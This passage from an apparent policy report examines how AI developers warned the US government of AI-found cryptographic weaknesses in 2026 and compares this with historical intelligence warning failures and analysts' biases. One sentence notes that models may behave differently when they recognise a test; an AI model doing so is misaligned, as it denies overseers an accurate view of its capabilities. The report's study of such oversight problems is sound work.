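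The first findings were public and harmless. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The model also sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800.

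Neither result threatened a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and the AES attack worked on seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needed an impossible amount of data. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies of the research to the US government and industry. The post ended with the question of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

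In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, and they withheld the exact dates of discovery, without which outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

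Anthropic probably discovered the more serious weaknesses after 28 July, when it described the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found so far. According to a source in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, the company's cryptography research had been on hold since October at the NSA's request. If both accounts are right, the agency probably learned of the weaknesses one to four months before the government warned the public on 2 December.

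The fullest account of the private talks is VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December that names none of its sources. It reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

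If that account is accurate, the companies gave a full capability warning, because they reported an unexpected improvement and explained what it could lead to. In the joint statement, the companies instead described weaknesses they had already found. The two accounts are compatible if the weaknesses reduce the resources an attack needs, but not enough to make it practical. The talks may also have begun with general progress and later turned to particular weaknesses.

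VandeHei reported that the administration then asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that all three had paused and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. Altman came closest to confirming one on the record when he told a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make" (quoted by Geo News).

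### Cryptography: the public warning

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cyber agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three companies welcomed the accompanying guidance.

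The guidance advised operators to list the encryption they use, prioritise equipment that nobody can update and remove several unapproved methods, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance did not claim anyone had broken those methods, and that it suggested larger versions of established ones as a stopgap. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move to newer methods. Anthropic and OpenAI later promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

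The explanation was much less clear than the advice. Two days before the advisory, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the two events, while Matishak and Martin noted that it was unclear which research the agencies meant. The confusion mattered because readers who thought the warning was about lattices could conclude that the government was telling everyone to adopt the methods AI had just weakened. The companies did not publicly rule this out until 5 December.

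The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no affected method, so experts guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical account by a security researcher, collected several of their guesses. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government or the labs had briefed, advised people to assume that the two main families of web encryption were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described one widely used standard as broken, in the technical sense. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into a strategic priority, and that it was not a tactical emergency.

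Secrecy caused harm beyond embarrassment. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price, and Soghoian worried that frightened organisations would rush the change and take down important systems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Officials had a good reason to hold back, since even naming the affected method would show attackers where to look. But they could have said which research the warning did *not* concern without revealing anything sensitive.

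The lead time is uncertain because it depends on when a rival finds the same weaknesses. A Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If that is right and Anthropic had its findings by mid-October, a Chinese developer could have a comparable model by mid-January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting even their own systems. That model might not find the same weaknesses. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect data that has already been copied.

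### Should the research slow down?

According to the Reuters sources, the NSA has also shared proposed rules with AI companies. These would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Mandatory clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

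Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known case against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports closer cooperation between AI companies and security agencies, and accepts that researchers should handle and publish dangerous findings carefully while others prepare, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Mathematical discoveries also may not stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause might stop defenders from learning what attackers will find anyway.

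Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that financial interest, and people with different interests also make it. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Citing Goldwasser in their joint statement was the closest Anthropic and OpenAI came to publicly disagreeing with the NSA.

The case for a pause is that spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival would get such attacks sooner by stealing American work or by doing the research itself. If Chinese models really are only 90 days behind, a long pause would deny defenders knowledge they need while delaying China very little. A pause of a few weeks, while the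 companies tighten their security, is easier to defend. Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources.

### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Were officials told before the public? | Government response | Lead time | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 2025 | Possibly, through testing agreements | No decision clearly traceable to the notices | Just under five months from the first notice to the first "High" product | Nothing important |
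| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, on an unpublished date | Warned the heads of large banks | At most ten weeks before wider release | The first reports of the bank meeting |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Yes, before launch | Asked to approve customers one by one | Unknown | How the request arose |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Yes, probably one to four months before | Asked for a pause, then issued a public advisory | Unknown; depends on rivals | The pause and the proposed rules |

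Officials responded most strongly when they could check the claim or already understood the danger. They could test whether a software flaw worked, and the NSA employs people who can judge an attack on a cipher. The biology notices relied on a judgement about what a novice might manage in a laboratory, which nobody could test quickly. Those notices also included no request for a particular decision, whereas the Mythos warning included a task for defenders and the December advisory included a list of steps.

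Early warnings did not always give the people at risk time to act. The biology notices gave the longest documented lead time but had the least visible effect. In the cryptography case, the government may have known for months, but most organisations that use the affected methods learned of the problem on 2 December. In the spring, maintainers of open-source software received thousands of specific reports, more than they could deal with.

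In June and again in the autumn, the government's quickest response was to restrict the developer, because officials can reach three or four AI companies with a few phone calls, while replacing encryption or repairing software requires work by thousands of organisations. So the company that reports a danger is also the one most likely to be harmed by the immediate response. Axios suggested in June that the best American developers might hesitate to show their most capable models for fear of further intervention. VandeHei's later report that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" in private would give them more reason for caution, if it is accurate.

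So far, the public evidence does not show that developers have stopped warning governments. Anthropic shared its HAWK and AES results with the government only weeks after the export controls, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reported the more serious weaknesses after that summer's restrictions. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because a warning that a company decides not to give leaves no public trace. These findings were also unusually hard to withhold, since the companies' own systems depend on the same encryption and a rival lab could have reported the problem first.

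Developers could also respond to restrictions by testing their models less thoroughly. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses because they chose to spend money and skilled staff time testing unreleased models on cryptography. A company that expects a discovery to halt its research or delay its next product could skip that test. It would then have nothing to report, so it wouldn't break a promise to report what it knows.

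## Why have governments missed or ignored warnings in the past?

AI developers have been sending capability warnings for less than two years, which is too short a time to show why some fail. Intelligence services have warned governments about attacks for much longer, and investigators have had time to work out what went wrong. The six cases below involve failures at different stages between detection and action. Four ended in surprise attacks. In the other two, American leaders believed a false warning about Iraq, and several European governments dismissed an accurate one about Ukraine.

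### Three surprise attacks: 1941, 1973 and 2001

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from a Japanese fleet attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American commanders already expected war. Ten days earlier, Washington had sent them a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. Japan did attack the first two on the first day and Borneo a week later, but the warning left out Hawaii. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the American fleet's annual exercises since 1928.

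Detection failed first, because nobody on the American side had found the Japanese carriers. Parker, who wrote an official history of the navy's code-breaking, found Japanese messages that clearly pointed to a massive carrier strike force, but the navy did not translate them until 1945. Action failed too. The army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, took his orders mainly as a warning about sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could protect them. This made them easier to bomb.

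Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather at the borders, but its analysts were convinced that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an influential article on intelligence failure, Betts (1978) blames the surprise largely on officials who disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted finished reports. Betts adds that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the threat of war more seriously than the intelligence officers did in May, when no attack came. By October, when the danger was real, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them.

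Believing the warning would also have meant calling up the reserves. Ikani (2025) notes in *Beyond the Binary* that Israeli leaders hesitated to do this because it would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. They began the call-up only on the morning of the attack, after a well-placed Egyptian source had told Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would start that day. Israel had misjudged or disbelieved the evidence for weeks, and the correct warning left it only hours to act.

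Before al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the government had strategic warning of an attack but little tactical warning of when or where it would happen. The president's intelligence brief of 6 August included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which gave no date or definite target. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA knew by March 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, yet the agency did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, blame legal and cultural barriers that kept foreign intelligence and domestic police from sharing information in time. Ikani points out that the administration was also not very receptive to warnings about terrorists because it had built its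 security policy around missile defence.

### Iraq, Ukraine and Israel, 2002 to 2023

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq "has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, earlier deceptions and repeated obstruction of UN inspectors influenced the agencies. The flaw in this reasoning is that once analysts assume a government is hiding something, they stop treating a failure to find it as evidence that it does not exist. The case for biological weapons also relied heavily on an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, whom the CIA could not question until 2004 and who later admitted inventing the story. After the 2003 invasion, American forces found no active weapons programme.

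Before the Iraq war, intelligence agencies got the assessment wrong, but every later step worked. The agencies sent the warning, leaders believed it, and the government acted on it. Some of those leaders may have wanted the war anyway, but the assessment helped them make the case for it.

Some governments doubted the accurate warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a republished Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes how American and British agencies got detailed and accurate information about Russia's war plans. In late 2021, the CIA's director, William Burns, spoke to Vladimir Putin by phone about the plans, and Putin invaded about three and a half months later. President Biden's administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced. NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* reports that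 even Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was sceptical. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to escape by road.

Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to the mistake over Iraq in 2002 and to Washington's surprise when Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021. Ikani quotes a French insider who recalled that American intelligence was "considered to be prone to political manipulation". If that is right, the false alarm over Iraq still made American warnings less credible twenty years later.

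Others disagree about whether the doubters had enough evidence. In the preface to *Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS, Beatrice Heuser argues that strategic failures usually come from misread evidence, not poor reporting. A commentary on Nordot argues that the United States did not share the details widely, citing Kahl's presence in Kyiv as proof. The trip is weak evidence, because a spy chief who had seen every detail and disbelieved it might also have gone. Both explanations can be partly true. A government that receives only conclusions has to rely on its opinion of the sender, which was low in the French government's case.

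On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. In November, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year beforehand. In July 2023, an Israeli signals analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The newspaper could not establish whether the prime minister or other top politicians had seen the plan. The military's inquiry, published in 2025, found that officers had long believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war. They had detected the plan but misjudged Hamas's will and ability to carry it out.

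### Signals lost in noise

Most later work on surprise starts from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which separates signals, the evidence of the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. In 1941, American officials held decoded cables and reports of ship movements that pointed towards Hawaii. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, they also had reports that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made them less alert. "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," Wohlstetter wrote, in a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. On this account, collecting more information may not help, because it adds noise as well as signals.

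Noise explains Pearl Harbor less well than it once seemed to. Nobody in Washington could read Parker's untranslated messages, so they were not lost in noise. Similarly, before the attacks of September 2001, the government had plenty of alarming reports, but none gave the date and targets. Noise accounts for even less of what happened before Yom Kippur and October 2023, when Israeli officers had the important evidence and explained it away.

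In the case of Iraq, analysts mistook noise for a signal. Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise explains why mixed evidence leads to mistakes, but not why people sometimes see too little danger in it and sometimes too much, which depends on what they expected to find.

### Leaders who do not believe

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, had described one reason: people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and by then it is usually too late. The passage, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), also lists dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

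Betts's 1978 article argues more broadly that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and reforms fade as people forget the last disaster. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders face constant alarms. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to attack every conclusion, colleagues may learn to treat the objections as a formality. *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic's 2007 review of a later book by Betts, gives an example from after 2001. A commission wanted more centres that would combine the work of several agencies, and Betts replied that they would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

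A warning can fail among experts before a leader has the chance to ignore it. Disbelief explains a lot about the failures of 1973, 2022 and 2023, but it often came from experts, whereas Betts's account suggests that stubborn politicians reject what informed analysts tell them. In Israel in 1973, the intelligence service was the main source of reassurance, and the chief of staff had been the worried one in May. In 2023, as far as anyone has shown, the warnings were dismissed inside the army.

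The other two cases fit Betts's account less well. Betts later concluded that the main intelligence failure before the September 2001 attacks was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information", which is a fault in the warning itself. Before the Iraq war, leaders believed their agencies too readily, but not on everything. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of work by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes the common view that the same administration dismissed its analysts' doubts about Saddam's links to al-Qaeda and about whether Iraq would be stable after an invasion. Leaders who accept only the estimates that suit their plans will both miss real threats and act on false alarms.

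The claim that some failure is inevitable is compatible with almost any rate of failure, so six cases cannot test it. It would be true of a government that missed one danger in ten and of one that missed nine in ten, though the first would do far better.

### Precise evidence and willing leaders

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence failures with successes. He finds that a warning prevents an attack when the intelligence is precise and tactical and decision-makers are willing to listen and act. He rejects the popular idea that agencies mainly need more imagination or better ways to "connect the dots".

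The best comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. In between, naval code-breakers under Joseph Rochefort had learned to read parts of a key Japanese naval code. They concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway, as the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes. The fleet's commander, Chester Nimitz, believed them and ambushed the Japanese carriers. The adversary and much of the organisation were the same as at Pearl Harbor, but the evidence was better and the commanders were more willing to believe it.

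Both things changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Reviewers of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* have also read his account of it differently. Reinhold takes Dahl to mean that the commanders at Pearl Harbor lacked tactical intelligence and also reacted badly to what they had. In Sculerati's reading, the information was available in both battles, which leaves receptivity as the main difference. Parker's findings favour Reinhold's reading.

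Here is how Dahl's two conditions apply to the six cases, with Midway for comparison.

| Case | Precise tactical evidence? | Receptive decision-makers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | No | Partly; they expected war, but elsewhere | Surprise |
| Midway, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Successful ambush |
| Yom Kippur, 1973 | Only in the last hours | Not until the last hours | Surprise |
| September 2001 | No | Little | Surprise |
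| Iraq, 2002 | It seemed so, but key parts were false | Yes | War over weapons that did not exist |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Yes in Washington and London; no in Paris and Berlin | Invasion went ahead; allies unevenly prepared |
| Hamas, 2023 | A detailed plan, but no date | No | Surprise |

The four surprise attacks fit well, since none of them met both conditions in time. Iraq is a serious problem for Dahl's test, because Curveball's story was detailed and leaders were receptive, so the warning should have worked, but the story was false. Detail makes a claim easier to act on and to check, but it isn't a sign that the claim is true until somebody checks it. Dahl studied attacks, where the danger was real by definition, so the book has little to offer on false alarms.

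Ukraine shows another limit, because Russia invaded even though Washington had precise evidence and believed it. The warning did give Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces. Reinhold makes a similar complaint about some of Dahl's other cases, such as the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it is hard to see what the United States could have done even with perfect intelligence. Reinhold also notes that Dahl covers the American failure to foresee the 1973 war but not the more instructive question of how Israeli leaders treated their own intelligence.

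How precise a warning must be depends on the recipient's job. Sculerati, a retired air force colonel, points out that military commanders are used to uncertainty and may act on incomplete information from a source they trust. Police and prosecutors have to build a case for court, so they often set ambiguous information aside. A fleet commander might therefore act on a warning that the FBI would find too weak.

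### Warning as persuasion

Dahl shows that receptive leaders matter but explains little about what makes them receptive. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) tries to explain this by treating a warning as an attempt to persuade. A warning may contain a knowledge claim about what is happening, a relevance claim about why it matters to the receiver, and an action claim about what the receiver should do. Its success depends on the type of conflict, the political setting and the relationship between sender and receiver. The book that contains this theory examines warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine between 1994 and 2014.

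Two publications also place some of the responsibility for ignored warnings on the people who give them. In *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* (King's College London, 2019), Meyer asks whether scholars have exaggerated how good most warnings were and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe. *Warning about Conflicts and Pandemics* (PeaceLab, 2020), written during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that experts should not blame decision-makers alone.

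Persuasion explains the Ukraine case better than any rival account. Several governments heard much the same warning at about the same time but reacted differently because they trusted the sender to different degrees. Persuasion also helps explain smaller failures elsewhere. Short received a warning in Hawaii but prepared for the wrong danger, so the action claim failed even though the knowledge claim was sound. Elazar's standing with colleagues had fallen since May 1973. The Israeli analyst in 2023 had good evidence but had to convince a more senior officer who thought the scenario absurd.

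The theory is less useful for September 2001, because the main problem was that no one had assembled the evidence for a specific warning. Iraq is a difficult case for the theory, as it was for Dahl, because the senders persuaded their audience but were wrong. A theory of persuasion can explain who believes a warning, but people who use it to make their warnings more convincing will also make false ones more convincing unless they improve the evidence.

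### Degrees of success

Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures because the label depends on how events turn out and hides which part of the process broke. If analysts detect a threat and report it clearly but leaders ignore it, calling the whole process a failure could lead to needless reform of the part that worked.

Ikani instead scores each warning on three dimensions: analytical (how accurate and timely the understanding of the threat was), process (whether the warning reached people able to act) and political (how receptive they were). Each score has five levels, from full success to complete failure. By this standard, a warning can be a full success even if the attack still happens, as long as decision-makers receive it in time, take it seriously, understand it and see that they are responsible for responding.

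One of Ikani's examples, Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, shows why separate scores help. Analysts knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's computers. That September, an FBI agent phoned the committee, and the switchboard passed the call to a general help desk. The agent later reached an employee, who doubted that the caller was really from the FBI and wrote a memo that did not raise alarm. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of its emails the following month. Ikani scores this as a full analytical success, a significant failure of process and a mixed political result.

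Ikani's method is most useful for two of the six cases, Ukraine and Iraq. In 2022, the American warning about Ukraine succeeded in Washington but failed politically in Berlin, so a single verdict would make little sense. The estimate on Iraq scores well on process but badly on analysis. Its political score depends on why leaders believed it, because Ikani requires them to judge a warning on its substance. If they believed it because they wanted a war, it was not a political success.

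The scheme is better at describing warnings than at predicting whether they will succeed. Ikani calls good analysis, effective process and political receptivity the necessary and sufficient conditions for success, but that is close to a definition of success, and an investigator can usually score them only afterwards. The account of trade-offs is more useful to someone writing a warning. Simplifying a finding to make it persuasive may make it less accurate, and rushing to send it leaves less time to check it. The Iraq estimate had both problems, since the agencies wrote it in a few weeks and stated its main conclusions more firmly than the evidence justified.

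None of these accounts explains all six cases, but they partly address different stages of warning. Wohlstetter's covers detection and assessment, Betts's and Meyer's cover whether decision-makers believe a warning, and Dahl's covers the evidence that makes somebody act. They disagree most about whether an agency should spend its next dollar on better evidence or on better relations with decision-makers. Evidence was the larger problem in 1941, 2001 and 2002, and belief was in 1973, 2022 and 2023. An agency that improved only one of them would have remained exposed to about half of these disasters.

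### Hindsight and famous failures

The count of three against three should not be taken too seriously, because these cases are famous for having gone badly. Historians also knew how each case ended before they began studying it. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, an article on how investigators analyse accidents, describes hindsight bias as the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it happens than before. Someone who knows the outcome finds it harder to imagine other outcomes, and then picks out the chain of causes that led to the one that occurred.

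Writing on Pearl Harbor shows how hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in different parts of the harbour, and American code-breakers read the message that autumn. *The Question of Sabotage*, a declassified study, quotes a retired admiral, Robert Theobald, who claimed that "no military intelligence organization could fail" to see this as preparation for a surprise attack. But Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in other ports too. The Honolulu message was unusually detailed, and an alert analyst might well have flagged it, but Theobald's certainty comes from knowing that Japan later attacked Pearl Harbor.

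In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer suggest a fairer way to investigate, which is to ask who was surprised, in what way and when, and to allow for circumstances that made the event hard to foresee. For the October 2023 attack, this approach would distinguish the colonel, who had the plan and the analyst's warning, from a minister who may have seen neither.

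Selection bias is a harder problem than hindsight. Successful attacks lead to inquiries, but a warning that prevents an attack may leave nothing to investigate. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, pointed out that an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack, which makes the analysts who predicted it look wrong. Elazar's alarm in May 1973 could in principle have been such a case, but nobody can tell from the lack of an attack alone.

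Histories of failure also leave out the warnings that officials were right to ignore. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and supposedly said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars. People who warned of war were wrong in most years, and a government that mobilised each time would have spent heavily. But anyone who studied only 1914 and 1939 would conclude that the Foreign Office should have listened to them.

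Dahl's comparison with successes corrects part of this bias, and the book includes a list of failed plots against American targets from 1987 to 2012. But the comparison still leaves out false alarms, where there was no attacker. The history of intelligence is therefore useful for learning how warnings can fail, but it is poor evidence of how often they fail or how often officials are wrong to dismiss them.

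### How far the comparison with AI goes

A warning about AI capabilities has to pass through the same chain. Officials who have seen AI fail at simple tasks may dismiss evidence of a new ability, as the colonel dismissed the Hamas exercise. Developers are also what Meyer and colleagues call outsiders, closer to journalists and charities than to a government's own diplomats and analysts. Even if they know exactly what their model can do, their warning may reach only the equivalent of a help desk.

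The Soviet atomic bomb is in some ways a closer parallel than any of the six attacks. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually but got the date wrong by years, and the August 1949 test helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. Langan Riekhof and Lin use it as an example of a technological surprise mainly about timing. They add that a real breakthrough can be hard to tell from an error when scientists first report it. Cold fusion would have been revolutionary if it had worked, but it turned out to be a mistake.

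The most obvious difference is that a jump in AI capability may involve no hostile planner. Japan and Hamas hid what they were doing, and Russia disguised its build-up as exercises. A developer that discovers a jump in its own model can inspect the model, and nobody may have intended the new ability. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that technological disruptions can occur without human intention. This should make AI warnings more reliable than estimates of an enemy's plans. The advantage shrinks if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly can do. The developer has no such advantage in judging what a foreign rival has built or what criminals will do with a released model, and may know less about these than the intelligence services.

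Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States declassified some of what it knew about Putin's plans, partly to make it harder for Russia to invent a pretext. Revealing those plans did not make Russia better able to attack, but publishing the details of a weakness in encryption could help every capable attacker exploit it.

Unlike an intelligence agency, an AI developer built the danger it is warning about. The CIA could not stop the Russian invasion, but a developer can hold its model back and so has some control over the lead time. The government can also respond to a warning by restricting the developer, as it did in June 2026. A warning can therefore lose a developer customers, a risk an intelligence agency does not normally face, though its officers may suffer for an unwelcome report. A developer has commercial reasons both to exaggerate what its model can do and to keep quiet, so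 governments have more reason to doubt its motives than France had to doubt the CIA in 2022.

A sceptical government can ask for a capability test to be repeated. An official in Paris in January 2022 had no such way to check the warning of an invasion. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy twelve times, and another body could in principle repeat the exercise on a different network. Outside testing would also have been the natural way to check Curveball's claims, but nobody was able to do it. Repeated runs on the same range, however, share any flaws in that range, including the configuration mistake that helped the models in this case. Tests also measure only the ability, so governments still have to judge what people will do with it.

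Repeatable tests also ease the problem that Shlaim described. When an attacker cancels a war, the evidence that the warning was right may disappear with the plan. If hospitals and banks repair their software after a warning about AI and no wave of attacks follows, sceptics may still call it a false alarm. But testers can run the same model against copies of the old software to find out whether the flaws were as dangerous as the developer claimed.

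## Which biases distort the people who write and read warnings?

Much of the disbelief in 1973, 2022 and 2023 came from well-informed experts, most of them sincere. The best-known psychological explanation of such mistakes in intelligence work comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer (1999). Heuer argued that major failures usually happen because analysts misread or dismiss information they already have. He based this on published laboratory experiments, many using simple materials such as playing cards, so applying the results to officials and AI developers takes some inference.

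### Fitting new evidence to an old view

People tend to see what they expect, and they need more and clearer evidence to recognise something unexpected. In an experiment Heuer describes, volunteers briefly saw playing cards, some of which had the wrong colours, such as red spades. They identified the normal cards faster and more accurately. They improved after learning that altered cards existed, but still did worse on those than on normal ones.

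Gradual change is also easy to miss. When volunteers looked through a series of drawings that slowly turned a man into a woman, they went on seeing a man long after a newcomer would have seen a woman. In another experiment, researchers projected blurred pictures of everyday things and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the first picture, and the longer people looked at it, the sharper it had to become before they could identify it. Heuer's explanation is that people guess early and then need much more evidence to overturn the guess than they needed to form it.

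Heuer reports that before German reunification, generalist supervisors had to prod some specialists on Germany into accepting how much was changing. If the same is true of AI, a specialist who has followed every model since chatbots failed at arithmetic may be slower to recognise a capability jump than a newcomer. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, according to an official review that Heuer quotes, American analysts compared each day's reports with the previous day's and did not examine the evidence as a whole. A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could make the same mistake, so it should also compare the model with one from a year earlier.

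Heuer found that more detail about factors an analyst has already considered raises the analyst's confidence but does little to improve accuracy. Ten more hacking tests of the same type could therefore make a safety report more convincing without making its conclusion more reliable.

### Anchoring on the last estimate

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of the same book, Heuer describes an experiment in which students adjusted an arbitrary starting number to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who started from 10% gave an average answer of 25%, while those who started from 65% averaged 45%.

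An official is likely to anchor on the last model they used or the last briefing they heard. An official who stopped following UK AISI's network tests in April 2026 would have needed to adjust their expectations a lot by the time of the Zero Energy results in December.

Earlier hype can distort officials' judgement. Those who accepted an exaggerated claim may anchor on it and go on overrating AI, while those who saw the claim fail may distrust the next developer who makes a claim. Better numbers might help the first group, but the second needs a reason to trust the source.

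Telling people about anchoring does not reliably prevent it. Heuer suggests ignoring all earlier estimates and thinking the problem through from the beginning, but concedes that no experiment shows that people can do this or that it works.

### Assuming that others think as we do

In the introduction to Heuer's book, Jack Davis, another CIA veteran, writes that analysts who call a foreign government's behaviour irrational have often projected American values onto it instead of working out how the situation looks from the other side. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging.

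A developer can misjudge both attackers and readers in this way. Its security staff may assume that criminals would use a model as carefully as the staff would, and so dismiss a crude method that works well enough for theft. The staff may also assume that an official will understand what a model's success on a test network implies. The official may assume that an AI company thinks like a weapons contractor, and so read an honest statement of uncertainty as a negotiating position.

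### The need for a settled answer

People differ in their need for cognitive closure, the psychological term for the desire for a definite answer. Those with a strong need tend to accept an early answer and then stop considering alternatives. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) uses this idea to explain why Egypt's attack surprised Israel in 1973. It argues that leading figures in Israeli intelligence, notably the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and the senior Egypt analyst, Yona Bandman, had a strong need for closure and "froze" on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely. The day before the war, Bandman wrote an assessment that described Egyptian preparations consistent with an attack but still concluded that war was improbable.

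This adds to Heuer's account because, if everyone fits evidence to expectations but some people do so much more than others, it matters who holds the key posts. But nobody tested the two officers' personalities at the time, and the people who made the diagnosis knew how badly things had turned out. Some of the officers' confidence may also have come simply from the fact that war had not broken out in May 1973.

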